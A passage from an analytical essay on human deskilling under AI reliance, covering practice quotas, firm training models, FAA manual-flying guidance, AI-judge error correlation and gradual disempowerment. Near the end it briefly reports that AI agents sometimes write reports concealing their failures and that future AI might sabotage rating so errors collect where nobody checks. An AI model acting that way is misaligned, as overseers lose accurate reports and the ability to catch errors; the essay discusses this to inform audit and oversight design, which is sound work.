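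Fast decay makes practice less effective and also more expensive, because people do the practice tasks badly. Small practice requirements can then be the worst value, because when Δ is above 1, each extra hour of practice adds more skill than the one before. At Δ = 2, raising practice from 20% to 40% lowers the break-even loss from $1.42 million to $1.04 million.

The condition leaves out several things. Partial skill may prevent none of the loss, since someone who remembers a third of how to land a plane cannot land it. In that case, the last column of the table matters more than the others. Skill also takes time to reach zero, so practice is worth less in the early years than the table shows. On the other hand, practice may help people catch errors while the AI is running.

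Required practice can also lead people to choose to do more of the work themselves. In Huang and Vishnoi's model with Δ = 0.1, 20% practice raises skill above the level of a weaker AI (A = 0.5), and people then voluntarily take work back. With a stronger AI (A = 0.9), skill stops at 0.71, below the AI's level, and people keep delegating as much as the rule allows.

Huang and Vishnoi also consider a gentler measure, in which people learn to cut back on the AI faster whenever it does worse than they do. People then keep their skill from a wider range of starting points. But this doesn't help someone who is never better than the AI, whereas required practice still would help.

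### A 92% gain from a low starting point

The best-known figure for required practice comes from *The enrichment paradox*, which reports that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more skill. Its simulations with A = 0.9 gave these results:

| Required practice | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The 92% gain is a rise in skill from 0.159 to 0.305. The simulated people start at about 0.8, so with 20% practice they still lose more than 60% of their skill. The paper says this rule preserves the majority of human capability, but its own "resilience threshold" is a skill of 0.5, which takes 40% practice to reach. In the $1 million example, the gain from 0.159 to 0.305 would pay for itself only if AI failures cost more than roughly $800,000 in an average year.

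The same model predicts that occasional AI failures help preserve skill. Average skill ends at 0.127 if the AI never fails and at 0.346 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time. *The enrichment paradox* calls this effect antifragility and recommends "fire drills" for AI failure.

In the model, failures help only because they force people to practise. The simulation of the 20% rule also includes failures in 5% of time steps, so people there lose access to the AI about a quarter of the time too, and they end up with similar skill. The result therefore supports planned drills more than unreliable AI, because drills provide the same practice at a time the employer can choose.

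The size of the effect is uncertain even within the model. Failures in 20% of time steps multiply final skill by 1.2 to 11, depending on the decay rate and how many tasks the AI can do. In a run in the paper's supplement with A = 0.9 and 5% failures, skill settles near 0.35, more than twice the 0.16 in the main text.

### Which workers a firm would train

A firm that requires practice without AI as insurance also has to decide whom to train. *Managing the Human Fallback* models that choice and separates progress in AI capability (how good the AI's work is when it functions) from progress in reliability (how often it functions).

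The model lasts two periods and concentrates on workers who are worse than the AI. The firm chooses how much to involve each worker in the task, from h = 0, where the AI does everything, to h = 1. If q is the chance that the AI fails:

output when the AI works = A + δh(S − A)

output when the AI fails = S

change in skill = (1 − q)(A − S) × [h(φq + γ) − γ]

Here δ is how strongly a worker's involvement affects output, φ is how fast workers learn and γ is how fast idle skill erodes. Skill stays level when h = γ / (φq + γ). With the paper's example values of φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, h must be 0.57 if the AI fails 45% of the time and 0.92 if it fails 5% of the time. When the AI is more reliable, people have fewer failures to practise on, so they have to be more involved the rest of the time.

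If workers cannot leave, the firm trains them only so that they can step in when the AI fails, and it sets the same target skill for everyone. In one of the paper's examples, where A is 0.5 and the AI fails 45% of the time in the first period and 35% in the second, the target is about 0.25. The firm fully involves workers with a skill below 0.22 in the task and leaves out those above 0.29 entirely.

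The weakest workers get the most training because they are furthest below the target. They learn more than others from the same involvement, but they also lower output more, and these two effects cancel out in the equations. The firm stops training workers once they reach the target because it must pay skilled workers more.

The reason to train shrinks quickly as the AI becomes more reliable. If the firm expects a second-period failure rate of 30% instead of 35%, the target drops to 0.08, and at 10% the firm has no reason to train anyone. A more capable AI in the second period makes no difference, because the fallback worker's skill matters only when the AI is not working.

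Few firms would accept an AI that fails this often. But the model counts only the ordinary output lost when the AI fails. In a hospital or a cockpit, one failure can do far more harm than that, which would justify training people even if the AI failed much less often.

The firm's training priorities can reverse when workers are free to change employers. The paper adds a second, identical firm and assumes that both pay the same wage for the same skill, as employers with fixed salary bands roughly do. The firms then compete for workers by offering jobs that build skill. They especially want to attract workers just below the AI's level, because involving them reduces output only slightly and, in this model, extra skill raises their future pay more than it would a beginner's. A firm that would have trained its weakest workers as a fallback may therefore concentrate on its strongest. Skilled workers'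 higher wages limit this effect, so in some cases the firm gives the most training to slightly less skilled workers.

Mobility can also reduce training, since workers may take their new skills to the other firm. In the model, this happens when workers care little about what a job teaches. If they care a lot, firms may train more than they would without mobility, or one firm may train workers while the other benefits from hiring them.

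With mobile workers, investment can also peak when the AI is moderately reliable, in one example when it fails about half the time. The paper assumes that people learn best from a mixture of working with a functioning AI and handling its failures, so learning is proportional to q(1 − q). A few more failures make the job more instructive, and therefore more attractive, when failures are rare, but mainly reduce profit when failures are already common.

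The peak weakens or disappears if people learn from only one of those two sources. It also matters little in practice if it occurs at a 50% failure rate. At failure rates that most firms would tolerate, more reliable AI leads firms in the example to invest less in people's skill, as it does in the model without mobility.

### Manual flying at airlines

Aviation regulators have dealt with this trade-off for years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, encourages airline pilots to fly by hand but sets no general quota. Its 2017 safety alert for operators, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, advises airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions permit, including whole departures and arrivals at least periodically. The captain decides case by case, based on factors such as weather, traffic, time of day and the crew's experience. The alert advises against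 quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a non-binding advisory circular that the agency lists as active, repeats this advice. It adds that airlines should plan how pilots will regain their skills after an absence, and should give regular time at the controls to pilots in enlarged crews, who may otherwise get little practice.

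*The enrichment paradox* says the FAA's alerts effectively make practice mandatory and cites them as a precedent for its own proposal. But the 2017 alert only recommends practice. It also warns about unsupported quotas, and that warning would apply to a 20% rule based on a simulation.

According to the FAA, airlines must train pilots in manoeuvres such as stall recovery, manually flown arrivals and flying without reliable airspeed readings. Pilots outside the airlines must complete regular flight reviews and meet recent-experience rules, which the FAA's *AC 61-98D* (2018) helps them follow. One rule lets pilots carry passengers only if they have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. Such a rule is easy to check, but a pilot can satisfy it without practising for an emergency.

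Encouragement alone may not change much. In January 2013, the FAA issued an alert encouraging manual flying. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General then examined nine randomly selected airlines for *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) and found that two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such conditions.

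Only two of the nine airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. FAA officials estimated that automation was on for 90% of flight time, but they had no industry-wide data and had not determined whether the agency's alert had led to more manual flying. Asking pilots how much they fly by hand is a poor substitute for records. In a 2010 study that the auditors cite, 80% of 30 experienced pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but their average scores on manual manoeuvres were below the FAA's standard.

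The audit covered few airlines and is a decade old, so practice may have improved since. In its *SAFO Survey for Training*, the FAA asks operators what they did in response to the 2017 alert and plans for 324 responses. An employer that wants to copy aviation should start by recording how much work people do without AI.

### Practice rules in medicine and firms

*Managing the Human Fallback* lists rules that institutions use to keep people involved, including AI-free settings, a minimum number of unaided cases before someone gets access to AI, and access in stages. Some institutions make people commit to a judgement before they consult the AI. The energy company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves first. The paper also cites a survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling, though their impressions don't measure how much skill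 anyone has lost.

Requiring trainees to complete a minimum number of unaided cases before they get access to AI helps those who might otherwise never learn the skill, but it does nothing to maintain the skill afterward. AI-free sessions can maintain it if they continue throughout a career. One participant in the radiation oncology study made a manual plan every week to stay in practice.

Having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's answer has a particular advantage as insurance, because the AI still checks the case. If the AI finds something the doctor missed, the patient loses little, so the practice mostly just takes up the doctor's time. The hospital also gets a record of the doctor's unaided judgements, which it can compare from year to year.

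Indirect evidence supports having people make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. Online workers who saw GPT-4's suggested labels adopted most of them, and fact-checkers did worse on difficult sentences when they saw an AI's verdict and reasoning. Judging independently first might have helped both groups. But the experiments compared people with and without AI help, so they do not show whether judging first helps people who then see the AI's answer. People who know that the AI's answer is coming may also put little thought into their own.

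### Handing a task back for ten minutes

A much shorter period of manual work can restore attention. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in a flight simulation similar to the one in the earlier complacency experiments. Partway through, they had some participants monitor the automated gauges by hand for ten minutes, then switched the automation back on. Those participants later caught more of the automation's failures than people whose gauges had stayed automated.

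Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the interruption probably worked by drawing attention back to the gauges. The experiment lasted only a few sessions, and it does not show how often a reviewer in an office or hospital would need the same interruption. Employers could find out by having reviewers do tasks without AI at different intervals and comparing how many planted errors they catch afterwards.

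Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI agents. The system that assigns work would occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise give to an AI, at a small loss of efficiency, to maintain their skills. Experts would also have to explain their judgements in detail or describe in advance how a plan might fail, which could keep them thinking about the work. Tomašev and colleagues have not tested the proposal.

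### When patients and customers pay the premium

In the $1 million example, the employer pays for the practice. In medicine, the practice may also harm some patients, who get a worse result because their doctor is working without AI that day. The benefit goes mostly to other people, who need care when the AI fails.

The Norwegian colonoscopy trial gives a rough idea of how practice without AI could affect patients. If the AI caused the whole rise in the inexperienced doctors' detection rate, about eight in every 100 of their patients would miss out on a detection on a practice day. The experienced doctors did no better with AI, so their patients might lose nothing. Practice is therefore likely to do the most harm to the patients of beginners, who also have the most to learn.

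A hospital can reduce the risk of this practice by having the AI or a senior doctor check the case after the beginner has reached a judgement. It could also limit practice to easy cases, much as captains following FAA guidance consider the weather and traffic before flying by hand. But people would then practise under the conditions in which they are least likely to need the skill.

### Simulators and drills for the wrong skill

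Simulators avoid this problem because mistakes in them hurt nobody. For much office and medical work, the simulator could be an archive of old cases with known outcomes, which staff would work through with the AI switched off. They would get immediate feedback, which real work often lacks, and the employer would pay only for their time. Where old cases resemble current ones, this should be cheaper insurance than unaided work on live cases.

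People who are required to practise may learn the exercises rather than the underlying skill. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General cites a 2013 NASA study in which airline pilots faced abnormal events, some in the predictable form common in training and some in a form closer to a real flight. The study found that responses learned in training may not carry over well to real flights. The FAA warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not measure pilots' underlying skill. It recommends adding unexpected scenarios and wants pilots to practise in real aircraft as well as simulators.

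A realistic drill can still train the wrong skill. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General cites a 1994 study that found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 US airline accidents, yet only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. More manual flying would not necessarily make pilots better at noticing when the automation is doing something wrong. The FAA also reports that pilots' manual errors in abnormal situations often involve weak cognitive skills, which fits the earlier simulator tests of airline pilots.

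An employer therefore has to decide which loss it is insuring against. To prepare for an outage, staff need practice at doing the whole job unaided, including early steps the AI normally handles, such as finding the relevant records. To catch errors while the AI is running, they need practice at reviewing outputs that contain realistic mistakes.

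## Whether the lost skill would have been worth keeping

An employer should pay for practice only if the skill is worth keeping. People have given up many skills without regret, and they may not miss some of those they now hand to AI.

### Skills that people gave up without harm

Few adults still do long division by hand or find their way with a paper map, and no disaster has followed. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) rates the calculator as neutral overall for people who have already mastered mental arithmetic. The calculator teaches them nothing new but gives them quick answers they can verify.

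MindBlog's *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025) reprints parts of an essay by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who argues that human capability lies partly in networks of people who make up for the gaps in each other's skills. Nobody can make a pencil alone, because making one takes the skills of foresters, miners, chemists and others. Someone who relies on AI for part of a job may just be adding one more dependence to the hundreds they already have.

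Caosun and Aral's model includes a case in which a total loss of skill does no harm. In the earlier example with β = 1, suppose that α, the part of the AI's contribution that does not depend on expertise, is 3 instead of 1. The decision-maker then hands everything over to the AI and the worker's skill falls to zero, but output settles at 2, twice what a fully skilled person produces without AI. But the AI in this model never fails, so nobody needs the skill as a fallback.

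*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) makes a similar argument about doctors. Their lost skills will presumably matter less as AI becomes more reliable, so the practical worry is how likely the AI is to fail, for how long, and what doctors could do instead. But some skills may also be valuable for their own sake or as part of a good life, in which case losing them would matter even if the AI never failed. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) accepts relying on a pocket calculator, but not on a language model to choose whom to date or to write one's first academic essay.

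### When adding a person makes the result worse

Keeping people involved can lower the quality of the work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

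Two of the tasks, which the same researchers tested in the same way, illustrate the difference:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people who lose skill at the task also get worse at using the AI's advice.

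Most of those experiments used simpler AI than today's language models, so they are now mainly of historical interest. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the findings for generative AI, using AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

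With a better AI, it also takes fewer mistakes by reviewers to cancel out the benefit of their corrections. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer corrects 60% of its errors, review still lowers overall accuracy if the reviewer wrongly changes more than about 0.6% of the correct outputs.

People can still add value if they do only the part they are good at. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person saw the AI's input and then made the final decision. Results were better in the 2026 analysis when people and AI divided the work, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, people who could see the AI's evidence but not its verdict decided by majority vote on the sentences it was least confident about. This removed more than a quarter of the AI's errors and raised overall accuracy from 87.7%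 to 91.3%.

These results weaken the case for having a person approve everything. They are weaker evidence on whether to keep the skill, because an average score can hide whether people prevented the few errors that would have done the most harm. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects people's skill over time.

### When it is reasonable to let a skill go

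Letting a skill go is reasonable under five conditions:

- The AI rarely fails.
- People notice when it does.
- A failure in one place does not make failures elsewhere more likely.
- People can undo the harm, and can relearn the skill or find a substitute in time.
- Someone or something else can check the work.

Calculators meet all five. They rarely go wrong, a dead battery is obvious, one broken calculator doesn't affect the others, and a replacement is cheap. Satellite navigation comes close, though a satellite failure would affect every user at once.

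AI that writes code or contracts may meet the first condition but not the second. The silent errors in the coding experiment passed the supplied checks, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that AI agents sometimes write reports that conceal their failures.

### Failures that happen everywhere at once

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each lose their AI on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals are without it on a typical day, and they can send urgent cases to their neighbours. If all the hospitals use the same AI, all 1,000 lose it together on three or four days a year. A hospital that looked only at its own failure rate would see no difference between these situations, but it would need much more skill of its own in the second, because no neighbour could help.

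Different AI systems can also make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for forecasts on 568 questions with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some of the correlation would arise among any forecasters, because a surprising event tends to mislead them all. The models tested are also now old. Spiro found no clear sign that the AI's biases had spread to people on the forecasting site that supplied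 the questions, but the test was too weak to rule out a modest effect.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

If people can no longer check an AI's work, another AI might do it for them. Hundreds of AI checkers could read all of it without getting bored. But a second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested AI judges that choose the better of two responses. They estimated how much independent evidence a group of n judges provides:

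equivalent number of independent judges = n / [1 + (n − 1) × (average correlation between errors)]

Ten judges built from small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

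This overlap greatly lowers the catch rate. Suppose two judges are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the second would disagree with 92% of the first one's mistakes. With 7.7 times as many shared errors, it would disagree with only about 38%.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge shared errors. Language models repeated nearly all of a specialised grading model's confident errors, even when run at high effort. Some of these may not be real mistakes, since the human graders did not always agree with one another or spell out their conventions.

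Human reviewers may not catch more errors than an AI checker would. In the coding experiment, people fixed only 39% of the silent errors, though that was a different task. A mediocre reviewer can be useful if they miss different errors than the AI checker does. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker AI judges to six strong ones, the group went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90% to 91.5%. People might add more variety, but the experiment did not test this. A majority vote of the three leading models was more accurate, at 93.3%, so variety cannot fully replace accuracy.

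Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure which errors the judges share. Somebody reliable has to label those examples. AI checkers could therefore greatly reduce the number of skilled people an organisation needs, but outside areas such as formal mathematics it would probably still need some.

### How long it takes to get a skill back

A former expert may relearn a skill in weeks, but an organisation whose experts have retired has to train new ones. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's productivity gains come mainly from people who developed their judgement before AI existed. Meanwhile, firms are hiring fewer of the juniors who would replace them.

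A firm's accounts may not show this problem. In the model in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), managers save on wages whether or not the firm still trains replacements for its experts. The paper suggests that firms also track rebuild time, calculated from the assessed skill of their staff. A firm could then compare that time with how long it could survive without its AI.

People may also keep relying on AI after it has lost its advantage. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, found that a temporary period of low prices can leave people reliant on AI after prices rise again, the same kind of hysteresis that Frigerio and colleagues found. Two populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, depending on how much of the expertise belongs to people who work without AI. A firm that plans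 to return to manual work if prices rise therefore needs to know who still has the skill.

### Choosing what the AI should aim at

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people with calculators still had to work out when and how to apply arithmetic, whereas AI increasingly does that too. Fan adds that societies used to adapt to new technology by educating people for work that machines could not yet do, but AI now operates at the most advanced level of that work.

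Reviewers look for mistakes, but they also judge whether the work serves the right purpose, which accuracy alone cannot settle. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, an outside evaluator such as a teacher or benchmark scores the person and the AI against a fixed target, so nobody has to choose the target. In radiation treatment, by contrast, one plan may spare more healthy tissue than another but risk undertreating the tumour. Even if an AI predicted both effects perfectly, someone would still have to decide which plan is better for the patient. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions about human preferences.

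Choosing aims does not always require skill at the work. A patient can say which side effects they most want to avoid without knowing how to design a treatment plan, but someone has to notice if the plan ignores their wishes. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) suggests that delegation may reduce hands-on practice while helping people become better supervisors. So the need to choose aims is a stronger reason to keep people skilled at judging work than to have everyone do it by hand.

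Competition could also override those judgements. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone by being more efficient, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well.

### Influence that depends on being useful

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. Citizens can vote, strike and boycott, and governments also depend on them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives governments a reason to educate their citizens and limits how badly they can treat them, because soldiers can refuse orders. If AI does this work better, that protection weakens. Voting and striking may also become less effective, since a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less to lose by ignoring its citizens.

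This can happen even if every AI system obeys. Companies and governments adopt AI because competitors do, and attempts to limit the damage can shift it elsewhere. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, it gains economic power over them.

As a partial precedent, Kulveit and colleagues cite states that are funded by oil revenue and have become less dependent on their citizens. The precedent is suggestive, but Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, and pensioners have political influence without working. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

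In this argument, people could keep every skill they have and still lose influence if AI becomes better and cheaper than they are. The models of skill loss add some detail about how dependence might grow. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace, which makes replacement more likely. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, the firm similarly trains workers less when it expects a more reliable AI.

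Hysteresis in skill could also make lost influence harder to regain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence is permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic way of restoring their influence. Lost skill could remove one of those ways. For example, people who cannot run a power grid without AI would struggle to take back control of it.

Most of the skill models leave out politics, ownership and law, so they cannot predict whether people who lose skill also lose power. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) does combine skill loss with institutional decline. But it takes its decay rates from research on different subjects, such as privatisation and organisational forgetting, so its forecasts are only illustrative.

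### Errors that collect where nobody looks

The models treat the AI's errors as random. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, the AI has a given chance of failing in each period, and in Huang and Vishnoi's model its performance varies around a fixed average. The AI's failure rate doesn't depend on what people check in either model.

Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs, and a perfect reviewer checks half of the outputs. If the errors are spread at random, the reviewer finds about 50 and can estimate the error rate correctly. If all 100 are in the unchecked half, the reviewer finds none and concludes that the AI is flawless. In a model where people sensibly check less as errors become rarer, the reviewer would then check even less.

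Errors could collect in this way for several reasons. Developers fix the errors that people report, so the remaining ones are more likely to be the kind people miss. If developers train the AI on approved outputs, they also reward mistakes that get past review. Jain and colleagues warn that future AI systems might sabotage the rating process, in which case errors would be most common where the AI predicted that nobody would look.

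This weakens the models' most reassuring results, such as the findings that people can stop checking once the error rate is low enough and that handing everything to a better AI permanently improves the work. Both depend on somebody having measured the error rate correctly. Random audits can do this if the AI cannot predict which outputs people will inspect and the auditors can recognise errors.
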